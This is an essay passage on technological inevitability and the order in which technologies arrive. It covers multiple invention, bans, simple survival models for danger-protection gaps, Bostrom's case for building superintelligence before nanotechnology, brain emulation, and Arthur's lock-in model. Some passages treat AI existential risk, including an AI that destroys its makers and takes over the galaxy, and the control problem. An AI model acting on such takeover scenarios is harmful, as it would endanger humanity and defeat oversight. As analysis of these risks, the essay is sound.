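The main reason to believe the conjecture is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that enough investigators must also be paying attention to the problem. He noted that people had repeatedly rediscovered this idea too, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

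Merton had gone further in 1961 and argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work). On this view, when only one person made a discovery, others would have made it too if they had not heard about it first. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of Merton's arguments for this among the more plausible, namely that scientists worry so much about priority because they know that rivals are close behind. The case of the chemist Henry Cavendish is something like an experiment, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again. But Merton's principle is very hard to test. If we assume that others would have made every solitary discovery, no historical record could count against it.

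A list of coincidences also doesn't show how common they are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2 per cent reported that a rival had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5 per cent of projects would eventually be beaten to their result. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, which gives a nearly complete record. In that database, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The rate for patents was far lower, at about 0.02 per cent. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications.

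Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has the same chance h of finding it each year, the chance that nobody has found it after n years is (1 − h)^n. The table applies this formula to the two rates above and to the 10 per cent that Clancy suggests as a possible rate for important ideas.

| Chance of discovery per year | Still unfound after 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
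|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per cent | 99.6% | 98% | 82% |
| 2.5 per cent | 60% | 8% | practically 0% |
| 10 per cent | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

Clancy focuses mainly on the next two decades, a period in which other researchers are unlikely to come up with the idea in an ordinary paper independently. The longer periods on the right-hand side of the table matter more for the completion conjecture. Even if an idea had only a 0.02 per cent chance of being discovered each year, it would almost certainly turn up within 50,000 years as long as that chance persisted.

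The weak point is the assumption that the chance stays constant. Clancy allows that it could rise, as people fill in the knowledge around the missing idea, or fall, as they move on to other subjects. If it starts at 2.5 per cent and halves every ten years, the yearly chances add up to only about 37 per cent over all future time, and there is a 69 per cent chance that nobody ever finds the idea. So the conjecture holds only if interest in each important capability lasts or returns from time to time.

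Interest probably lasts longer where people can see that the reward is large. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and scientists worked hardest on the proteins that looked likely to earn the most citations. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust but their smaller offshoots are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them.

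Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) takes about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looks for other people who described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. Potter found at least one such attempt for 105 of the inventions, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The sample includes discoveries whose importance people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and Potter takes this as weak evidence that the risk Clancy describes is small.

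These figures depend heavily on judgment. Potter tried to exclude inventions that were copied, but he couldn't always tell which were. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanizing rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter's count is also well below what the law professor Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Still, the 85 inventions for which Potter found no second effort may have been just as inevitable as the rest, since a working invention gives other people a reason to stop trying.

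None of these counts can include a capability that everybody has missed. Bell and Gray also drew on the same published science, so we can infer from their case what would have happened without one of them, but much less about what would have happened in a different nineteenth century. The same is true of light bulbs, even though historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, according to Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable*. Kelly concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once.

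Societies that were cut off from each other are the closest thing we have to a second run of history. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the opposing side fell by 85 per cent, and the subjects that the two sides studied grew less similar each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. These cases show that isolated communities can miss each other's ideas for decades. Clancy adds that it is unclear whether the isolation did much harm to American mathematics as a whole.

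Agriculture is better evidence than any patent race, because the people who developed it had no common scientific literature. Ord notes that it began independently in at least five parts of the world. His counterexamples are the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, since scholars disagree about whether it would ever have happened if it had not started as it did. The alphabet is the weaker counterexample, because other peoples could copy it once it existed. Chinese writing also shows that a society can record its language without an alphabet, so a world that never found this convenient tool could still have had writing. The Industrial Revolution is harder to dismiss, because it happened recently and spread quickly, leaving no untouched society in which anyone could watch for a second one.

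### Laws and public feeling

People might also prevent a technology from arriving. Sandberg surveys such attempts, many of which failed. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please the dairy industry. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy across borders. Other restrictions have held up better, including the treaties against chemical weapons, blinding lasers and military weather modification, and the laws against human reproductive cloning.

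Sandberg thinks bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. He writes that "None of the bans have been watertight."

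Few of the successes count against the completion conjecture. Many states could make chemical weapons, so the treaty restricts the use of a capability that humanity already has. Cloning laws have met little resistance because hardly anyone wants to clone people. The 1977 weather treaty covers something that may not have been feasible, since US cloud seeding during the Vietnam War was unreliable. These restrictions are also decades old at most, while the conjecture has no deadline.

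Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) offers a stronger challenge to Bostrom's 2002 claim that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen considers the claim too dismissive of partial solutions, since a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has stopped some kinds of nuclear technology, or at least delayed them considerably, by making them too costly to develop rather than by outlawing them. He argues that commercial potential depends partly on what the public will accept, in reply to the possible objection that a technology that costs too much never had large commercial potential.

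Nielsen is right about this, and his point removes one common reason to think that the market will get everything built. It threatens the conjecture only if a technology has been stopped for good rather than delayed, and fifty years of evidence is not enough to tell which. By the same arithmetic as for rediscovery, a ban with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To keep a technology away forever, a ban would have to become steadily more secure, until it amounted to a lock-in. Sandberg doubts that this is possible for deadly technologies that small groups could develop, since any large population contains a few people who will try.

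A ban that eventually fails may still have a large effect, because it lengthens the time between the dangerous technology and whatever came before it. Nielsen gives the current example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen expects that others could eventually copy the machines, but that this might take well over a decade.

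### Ord's contingency test

If most important inventions would have come anyway, much of what looks like lasting progress only brings forward progress that would have happened later. Ord's test is whether somebody else would have done the same thing later. Suppose an invention makes every future year better by an amount a, so that over a future of T years it appears to be worth aT. If another inventor would have produced it L years later, it is worth only aL. With a lead of 20 years and a future of a million years, the true value is 1/50,000 of the apparent value. The same correction applies to changes that make each year better by a percentage, such as better health or a better understanding of morality, and Ord regards it as a serious challenge to many of them.

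We are rarely certain that somebody else would have done it. If q is the chance that nobody ever would, the expected value of the invention is

q·aT + (1 − q)·aL

The two terms are equal when q is about L/T, which is one in 50,000 in this example. Counting simultaneous inventions could not show that q is lower than that for a particular invention, so someone could argue that an invention's expected value lies mostly in the remote possibility that it was irreplaceable. But q can be that high only if there is a real chance that people would go on researching for a million years without finding the invention or a substitute. This could happen if everyone lost interest in the problem, as in the halving-rate example, but it is hard to believe of a capability that people badly want.

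Some changes pass the test much more easily. One is saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art, from destruction. Another is improving the values that guide humanity shortly before they become locked in, because reformers who came later could not change them. Ord thinks preventing an existential catastrophe passes most easily, since nobody could repair the loss afterwards.

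The test applies to harm as well. Bostrom imagines a technology that brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone in the world. If another country will develop it anyway, even a fairly altruistic scientist may decide to develop it first and take the benefit, reasoning that the harm will come regardless. But developing it first also makes the harm arrive sooner, and if a defence would have been ready by the time the other country succeeded, waiting would have prevented the harm.

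## How can the order of two technologies decide the outcome?

Even if two technologies are both certain to arrive, civilization may have one without the other for a time. If the first is a weapon and the second is the defence against it, civilization may end before the defence arrives. The completion conjecture is consistent with this, because it does not specify when each technology arrives.

### A danger and its protection

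Call the dangerous technology D and the protection P, and let T_D and T_P be the years in which they arrive. Suppose that existential catastrophe is possible only while D exists without P. During this gap the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far, is a constant h. The chance of getting through one year is then about 1 − h, and the chance of getting through the whole gap is

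S = exp(−h × gap), where gap = T_P − T_D

If P arrives first, there is no gap and S = 1.

Suppose D arrives in year 20, P arrives in year 30 and h is 1 per cent a year. Then h × gap is 0.1, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes when the dates change.

| Change | D arrives | P arrives | Gap | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 20 | year 30 | 10 years | 90.5% |
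| Both five years earlier | year 15 | year 25 | 10 years | 90.5% |
| P alone five years earlier | year 20 | year 25 | 5 years | 95.1% |
| D alone five years earlier | year 15 | year 30 | 15 years | 86.1% |
| P before D | year 20 | year 19 | none | 100% |

Every world that survives ends up with both technologies, so nobody could tell from a list of a civilization's inventions in the year 1000 which row of the table it had followed. The rows differ in how likely civilization is to survive.

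A uniform shift makes every technology arrive d years sooner, so it preserves the gaps between them and the order of invention. An uneven speed-up changes at least one gap. In the third and fourth rows, one technology arrives sooner and nothing arrives later. Moving P earlier roughly halves the risk of catastrophe, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, but moving D earlier raises it to 13.9 per cent, even though both changes look like progress.

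These effects are far larger than the direct value of earlier arrival. In the million-year example, where the whole future is worth about ten million units, moving all progress forward by a year gained at most 9 units. Cutting the gap from ten years to nine raises the chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 90,000 units, so shortening the gap by an hour is worth about as much as moving all progress forward by a year.

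Delaying D by five years also gives 95.1 per cent, since only the difference between the dates counts. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development. But the dates are not always independent, because researchers may be unable to design a protection until they can study the danger itself. If P always comes ten years after D, delaying D by five years delays P by five years too, so the chance of survival stays at 90.5 per cent and can be raised only by shortening the lag.

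Encryption against quantum computers is a case in which the protection can come first. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, but cryptographers can foresee this and design replacements in advance. Sandberg uses this as a clear example of differential technological development. Coming first may not be enough, however, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer is available. The new encryption therefore has to arrive earlier than the computer by as many years as the messages need to stay secret.

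Another simplification in the model is that P works perfectly. If P instead removed only nine-tenths of the hazard, leaving 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years after D arrives would be about 34 per cent with a ten-year gap and 35 per cent with a five-year one. The shorter gap would still make survival to any later date nearly a twentieth more likely, but the chance of survival would keep shrinking towards zero with either gap. The gap can settle the outcome only if P removes nearly all of the hazard or better protections follow.

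### What counts as an arrival?

A protective technology counts as having arrived only once people use it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, devices meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their adoption for many years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Using the date of invention as T_P would therefore have made the gap seem much shorter than it was.

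A technology may become dangerous only some time after its invention. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) considers advanced nanotechnology, meaning a machine that could build a large range of structures to atomic precision. If only one responsible laboratory has it, the hazard may be slight. But a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain, so Bostrom wants defences in place before many independent powers have the offensive capability.

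People can also lower h while they wait for P. Bostrom proposes temporary limits on the use of such machines, with thorough monitoring, until reliable countermeasures are ready. As a last resort, he would have a coalition of states impose the limits by force. If the limits halved h throughout a ten-year gap, the chance of survival would be 95.1 per cent, the same as if the gap were half as long. But a pre-emptive war might create its own hazard, which the calculation would have to include.

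### When the gap matters and when only the order does

In the table, risk builds up for as long as the gap lasts. The forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* calls this a *state risk* and gives asteroids as an example. If nobody tries to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from taking a particular technological step and does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

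Suppose that D is dangerous in this second way. If people first use D without P, there is a 10 per cent chance of immediate catastrophe and no danger afterwards. The chance of survival is now 90 per cent in each of the first four rows of the table and 100 per cent in the last. P removes the risk if it arrives even a day before people first use D, but it is useless if it arrives at any time after that.

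Hastening P a little has some value, because nobody knows when P or D will arrive. If the dates were known, a speed-up would seem pointless unless it put P ahead of D. Suppose P is equally likely to arrive at any time from ten years before D to thirty years after it. Each year by which people hasten P then adds 2.5 percentage points to its chance of coming first and 0.25 points to the chance of survival.

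The irreversible event could be extinction, or it could be the lock-in of a standard or of one group's values. The order matters because the second technology cannot undo what happened before it came.

If nothing irreversible can happen between two inventions, their order doesn't affect the end state. Cars came long before airbags and crumple zones, and many people died in crashes that they would now survive. But a civilization that has both cars and airbags is in much the same condition whether the airbags came ten years after the cars or eighty. In the model, this corresponds to setting h to zero, which makes the chance of survival 100 per cent in every row.

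One of Sandberg's imagined histories shows how to apply the test. In it, people develop vaccines before they begin long sea voyages, and the New World escapes its massive pandemics. Sandberg sees no strong reason to rule out that order. In actual history, vaccines came centuries after the voyages, when they could protect the survivors' descendants but could not bring back the societies that disease had destroyed. The order therefore had a permanent effect, even though humanity survived and obtained both technologies.

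In the other history, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, so there may be settlements beyond Earth by the time nuclear war is possible. This case is more doubtful, because a settlement would offer protection only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, and rockets would have to come early enough to leave time to build it. If rockets came only five years before the bomb, that world would be hardly any safer than ours.

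### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue that superintelligence should arrive before certain other technologies. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he argues that such an intellect could protect civilization from almost all natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. More importantly, it would make accidents with new technologies less likely, since it would make fewer mistakes than people and better recognize when to take precautions.

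Advanced nanotechnology is Bostrom's main example of a technology that should come later. He fears that tiny self-replicating machines capable of destroying the biosphere might be much easier to build than a defense against them. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible, but predicts that it would make weapons easier to develop and allow a very small industrial base to produce them quickly and cheaply.

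Bostrom argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that developing superintelligence before nanotechnology could reduce the number of risks humanity has to survive. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk whatever else it does. A civilization that develops nanotechnology first must survive both technologies, whereas one that starts with superintelligence may have to survive only that, because the superintelligence can then manage the other risks.

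Let a be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology causes one if people face it without superintelligent help. If a successful superintelligence removes the other danger entirely, the chances of survival are

Superintelligence first: 1 − a

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − a)

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which can serve as rough values here. Ord put the risk from AI this century at about 10 per cent. His figures for engineered pandemics and for other dangers from human activity, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8 per cent. With a at 10 per cent, and 8 per cent as an approximation for n, the chance of survival is 90 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 82.8 per cent if it comes second.

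The comparison depends on the completion conjecture, at least as it applies to AI. If humanity could develop nanotechnology and never build superintelligence, it would face only the 8 per cent risk, and its 92 per cent chance of survival would be better than under either order Bostrom compares. Someone who thinks a permanent ban on superintelligence is possible therefore has no reason to accept his conclusion.

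Bostrom's argument also depends on superintelligence reducing the danger from nanotechnology, though it need not eliminate it. If superintelligence removed only half of that danger, the chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.96, or 86.4 per cent, and developing superintelligence first would still be the better order. The argument fails only if superintelligence leaves the danger from nanotechnology unchanged or increases it.

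Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence. Nielsen replies that this is not obvious, and that superintelligence might add to the danger by helping attackers more than defenders. In the two-technology model, the chance of surviving a ten-year gap with a hazard of 1 per cent a year is 90.5 per cent. If research goes ten times as fast and the hazard stays the same, the gap shrinks to one year and the chance of survival rises to 99 per cent. If attackers also work ten times as fast and the hazard rises to 10 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 90.5 per cent again. If attackers gain more than that, it falls below 90.5 per cent.

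A reader of McAleese's report raised the related question of why an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, should reduce every other existential risk to almost nothing. McAleese answered that this follows from the definition, because an aligned system is not itself a threat and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to deal with the others. The first point is fair, but the second is a prediction that a definition cannot guarantee. Sandberg points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals and still invent technologies they cannot handle well.

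An opposing argument is that the dangers before AI are greater than they look. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives this argument in a summary of a conversation with Kenzi Amodei. We can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread among them, so at least one step between a young star and such a civilization must be very hard. If that step lies ahead of us, it is probably not an AI that destroys its makers and then takes over the surrounding galaxy, since we would expect to see the results elsewhere. This suggests a danger that arrives before AI. If n were 30 per cent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would fall to 63 per cent, and Bostrom's case would be much stronger.

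I would not put much weight on this. The hard step may be behind us, such as the origin of life, in which case the empty sky is not evidence about nanotechnology. Commenters on the guide added that an AI could destroy a civilization without colonizing space afterward, and that the known risks before AI do not look deadly enough to stop almost every civilization.

### The cost of lost preparation time

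In both formulas, superintelligence has the same risk in either order. But building it first may mean building it sooner, with less time to learn how to control it. McAleese thinks the lost time could cancel or even outweigh the benefit of the better order.

Let a_early be the risk from superintelligence if people rush to build it before nanotechnology, and a_late the risk if it comes afterwards. Superintelligence first is the better order only if

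a_early < a_late + n(1 − a_late)

With a_late at 10 per cent and n at 8 per cent, the right-hand side is 17.2 per cent, so haste is worthwhile only if it adds less than 7.2 percentage points to the risk from superintelligence. McAleese guesses that each year of research on AI alignment lowers that risk by about one point. If so, it would be worth giving up at most seven years of preparation to develop superintelligence first.

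The allowance is smaller if superintelligence is more dangerous, because escaping the risk from nanotechnology is worth less to a civilization that is more likely to fail at the next step. If a_late is 40 per cent, the allowance for added risk from haste is only 4.8 percentage points, or less than five years of research at the same rate.

The rate of one point a year is the weakest assumption here. A commenter doubted that research would take as long to bring the risk from 50 to 49 per cent as from 2 to 1 per cent. McAleese had assumed that growing numbers of researchers and more relevant experiments would offset diminishing returns, and later added a curve on which progress slows down. The shape of the curve matters mainly when the risk from superintelligence is high. If each decade of research halves the risk, the break-even point is nearly eight years with a_late at 10 per cent, about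 the same as before, but only about a year and a half with a_late at 40 per cent.

Time also helps only if people use it well. For transition risks in general, *State vs. step risk* finds no presumption for or against postponing the step. If careful laboratories waited for a decade while reckless ones caught up, a_late might be higher than a_early.

McAleese prefers to get the better order by slowing nanotechnology and other dangerous technologies, while either leaving the date of superintelligence unchanged or delaying it too. In the two-technology model, it made no difference whether people hastened P or delayed D. Here the choice matters because superintelligence, the protective technology, is itself dangerous, and more so if rushed. Delaying the other technologies avoids that added danger, but it requires many countries and companies to hold back at once, which McAleese concedes may be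 hard to achieve.

In 2003, Bostrom advised developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed conflict. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) partly separates the two aims. Under many assumptions, it favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

### Protections that create dangers

The model labels one technology D and the other P, but Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about which label a technology deserves. Superintelligence is an extreme example. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles, which looks purely defensive, would make war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation might strike first, and its rival might act rashly in response.

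The model can represent this by letting the work on P raise the hazard before P is finished. Suppose a crash programme shortens a ten-year gap to seven years but alarms a rival, which doubles the hazard to 2 per cent a year for those seven years. The chance that civilization survives until the protection arrives falls from 90.5 to 86.9 per cent, even though the protection arrives three years earlier.

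Vaccines come closer to being purely protective, and Nielsen thinks they are protective on balance. But an attacker that had immunized its own population could release a disease it would otherwise be afraid to use. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might limit the damage from global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, on which a large part of the world depends for food. Bostrom himself has warned against developing forms of geoengineering that individuals could use on their own.

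A protective technology can also make survival less valuable. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce a broad range of risks, because it helps governments enforce rules against dangerous research. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, and many people regard it as a tool of tyranny. The same trade-off applies to the world government in the bioweapons example. Surveillance that raised the chance of survival from 90.5 to 100 per cent would still lower the expected value of the future if it made every later year more than 9.5 per cent worse.

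Sometimes one tool is both the danger and the protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software that finds security flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. It warns that AI built for defence may also speed up offence and shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. The outcome then depends on whether defenders repair their systems before attackers start using the tool, rather than on the order of invention.

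*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same question about AI systems that do AI research. It asks whether people will be able to deploy the defensive uses of new capabilities before the harmful ones spread. The paper adds that a world where offence arrives first might still be stable if using it would lead to catastrophic harm, presumably because attackers would hold back for their own sake, which would keep h low during the gap. That may work for governments, but it offers little reassurance about the hate groups and lone individuals in Bostrom's nanotechnology example.

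People also misjudge technologies before they exist. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who gives both examples, thinks prediction is more reliable when a danger follows from a technology's defining features. For example, physicists could tell from the energy released by nuclear reactions that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs.

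Nielsen suspects that few people today would think that building superintelligence makes the world safer. He suggests that one possible reason is that public worry has shifted from nanotechnology, around 2002, to AI. He does not reject Bostrom's idea, though, and has come to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its defences.

### Brain emulation and a second transition

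The other ordering question in Bostrom's chapter is which of two routes to machine intelligence comes first. *Whole brain emulation*, or uploading, would involve scanning a human brain in detail and reproducing its workings on a computer. If emulations came before other kinds of artificial intelligence, the first powerful machine minds would be copies of people.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom finds a difficulty with each of three supposed advantages of emulations. We would understand their performance better than that of an unfamiliar AI, though less so once somebody modified them, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Emulations would inherit human motives, but these are often bad, and a copy accurate enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve them. The transition to machine intelligence might also be slower. That would give people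 more time to keep control, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom regards as a disadvantage.

The larger problem is that emulation would not remove the need to face AI later. Developing emulation first would therefore mean two risky transitions where one might be enough, as would developing nanotechnology before superintelligence. Let a be the risk from AI if it comes first, e the risk from the transition to emulations, and a′ the risk from AI once emulations exist. The chance of survival is 1 − a if AI comes first and (1 − e)(1 − a′) if emulations do, assuming that surviving AI leaves no separate danger from emulations.

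Suppose that the risk from AI is 10 per cent if AI comes first (a), and that the risk from emulations is 4 per cent if they come first (e). The first transition is then much safer with emulations, but the total risk is lower only if the later risk from AI (a′) is below 6.25 per cent. Emulations must therefore cut the risk from AI by more than 37.5 per cent.

If brain emulations came before AI, AI might be easier to control. Emulations could run fast and in large numbers, so the arrival of AI would be a smaller jump, and the AI would be closer in ability to the minds trying to control it. Emulations that were cleverer than ordinary humans might also be better at solving the control problem. The group that developed emulations first might have a long enough lead to build AI without close rivals, although that would give it a great deal of power.

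The attempt could also go wrong before there were any emulations. Scientists who study the brain closely enough to copy it may learn enough to build *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. Bostrom thinks this would probably be a bad result, since it might combine an alien mind with a design nobody fully understood. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an emulation project leads to neuromorphic AI instead, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. For the project to break even, a′ now has to be about 2.8 per cent, so emulations would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the original risk from AI.

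The numbers are invented, but they show why Bostrom can think emulation would probably make the first transition safer and still be unsure whether to promote it. He finds the case for promoting it stronger for someone who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem unaided and less worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition. The case is also stronger if emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway.

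The same uncertainty applies to nanotechnology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom allowed one main exception to the rule that superintelligence should come first. He argued that nanotechnology might be worth having earlier if it is important to reach superintelligence through emulations, because it would make uploading much easier. That route would mean facing nanotechnology, emulation and perhaps AI in turn. At the risks used above, 8 per cent for nanotechnology and 4 per cent for emulation, the chance of surviving the first two would be 88.3 per cent. This is lower than the 90 per cent chance of surviving AI alone, so the route would be more dangerous even if the last step were perfectly safe.

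## When does an early difference last, and when does it fade?

Extinction lasts because nobody is left to reverse it. Most other differences from a change of order are easier to undo. If one technology comes before another, the world might end up with a different technical standard, legal system or leading power, but later generations can usually change these. The order then affects the final state only if something prevents such changes and the two possible histories would not have converged anyway.

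### How a small early lead can take the whole market

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance can decide a lasting outcome even when everyone chooses sensibly. The working paper behind the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. At first people use both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road on the first morning. That side is now safer for the next driver, and before long everyone uses it.

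In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each person chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next person, which economists call *increasing returns*. One reason is that engineers improve a machine as they see it in use. Another is compatibility, since a railway gains more from a track gauge that connecting railways also use (see the encyclopedia entry *path dependence*).

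Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. To someone who prefers A, the two are worth

A: u + g·n_A

B: w + g·n_B

where u is greater than w, and g is the gain from each earlier adoption. This person will take B anyway if B's lead, n_B − n_A, is greater than (u − w)/g. People who prefer B switch to A at a corresponding point.

Suppose the technology a person prefers is worth 15 to them, the other is worth 10, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. A lead of two adoptions is worth only 4, so people still choose the technology they prefer. A lead of three is worth 6, which outweighs the preference of 5. The next person then takes the leading technology whatever their taste, which widens the lead, so every later customer takes it too.

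Suppose three people prefer technology A and three prefer B. If the three who prefer A choose first, A leads by three, and the others choose A as well. If the three who prefer B choose first, all six choose B. If the two groups alternate, neither technology gets far enough ahead to sway the other group, and either could still win. Only the order in which people choose differs between the three cases.

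Until one technology is three customers ahead, each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A's lead is x, its chance of taking the market is (x + 3)/6. That chance is one half at the outset, two-thirds if the first customer prefers A, and one-third if the first customer prefers B. The outcome is decided after nine customers on average, no matter how many millions come later.

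The technology most people prefer can also lose. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the formula for groups of unequal size. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, A's chance of taking the whole market in this example is 1/(1 + (0.4/0.6)³), or 77 per cent, and B takes it the other 23 per cent of the time.

### The same lead without increasing returns

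The early lead matters so much only because each adoption makes the next customer more likely to choose the same technology. Every case in the table starts with A three ahead after three customers, and the cases differ only in how an adoption affects later payoffs.

| Each adoption | The next customers | A's expected share after 100 more people | After 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 2 | all choose A | 100% | 100% |
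| adds nothing | follow their own taste | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| subtracts 2 | choose B until A's lead shrinks | about 50% | 50.0% |

The last row represents *diminishing returns*, where a lead tends to shrink. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. In the middle row, A's expected lead stays at three. But after 10,000 customers, chance alone will typically have put one technology or the other about a hundred ahead, so a lead of three makes no noticeable difference to the market.

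Increasing returns also have to be large enough to outweigh people's preferences. If each technology in the example stopped improving after two adoptions, the gain could never exceed 4. That is less than a preference worth 5, so both technologies would survive. Arthur therefore expects that rivals can share a market once people have learned all they can from using them.

The technology that wins may not be the one that would have been better in the long run. Suppose everyone has the same taste. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 110 to the next customer. If those 100 people had chosen B, it would be worth 308. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 for one customer would have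 been enough to make B win, because B would then have been worth 11 to the second person and A only 10. After 100 adoptions of A, the next customer would need a subsidy of more than 102 to choose B. A government can therefore influence the outcome cheaply for a short time, and only at great cost afterwards.

This model makes lock-in permanent by assuming that no third technology ever arrives and that people never stop needing one of the two. Arthur mentions that the hands of a clock made in 1433 for Florence cathedral turned anticlockwise, a convention that had died out by about 1550. The clockwise convention has held ever since, but it matters only while people read dials. The model explains why a standard survives competition from its old rivals, but it does not predict how long it will be before something makes all of them obsolete.

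### Tarsney's model of fading differences

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers when a difference of any kind lasts. Suppose some people try to bring about a state S, such as a just constitution or the survival of civilization. Their effort matters to the far future only if S would last once it existed and the lack of S would also have lasted. An event can therefore cancel the difference by ending S after the effort succeeded, as when a coup overthrows the constitution, or by bringing S about after the effort failed, as when a later generation writes the same constitution. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events", and once one of either kind has occurred, it no longer matters whether the effort succeeded.

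If these events come at a constant rate of r per year, r plays the same role as the constant hazard rate in the two-technology model. A difference has a chance of exp(−rt) of surviving for t years, and it lasts 1/r years on average. The rates of the two kinds of event add together. Suppose that each year a reform has a 0.2 per cent chance of being reversed, and that without it there would be a 0.8 per cent chance of someone else achieving it. Then r is 1 per cent, and the reform makes a difference for about 100 years on average. Even if it could never be reversed, the average would rise only to 125 years. This calculation expresses Ord's contingency test as a rate.

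| Rate of cancelling events per year | Average duration | Still there after 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 0.0135 per cent | 7,400 years | 87% | practically 0% |
| 0.0001 per cent | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.0000012 per cent | 83 million years | 99.999% | 99% |

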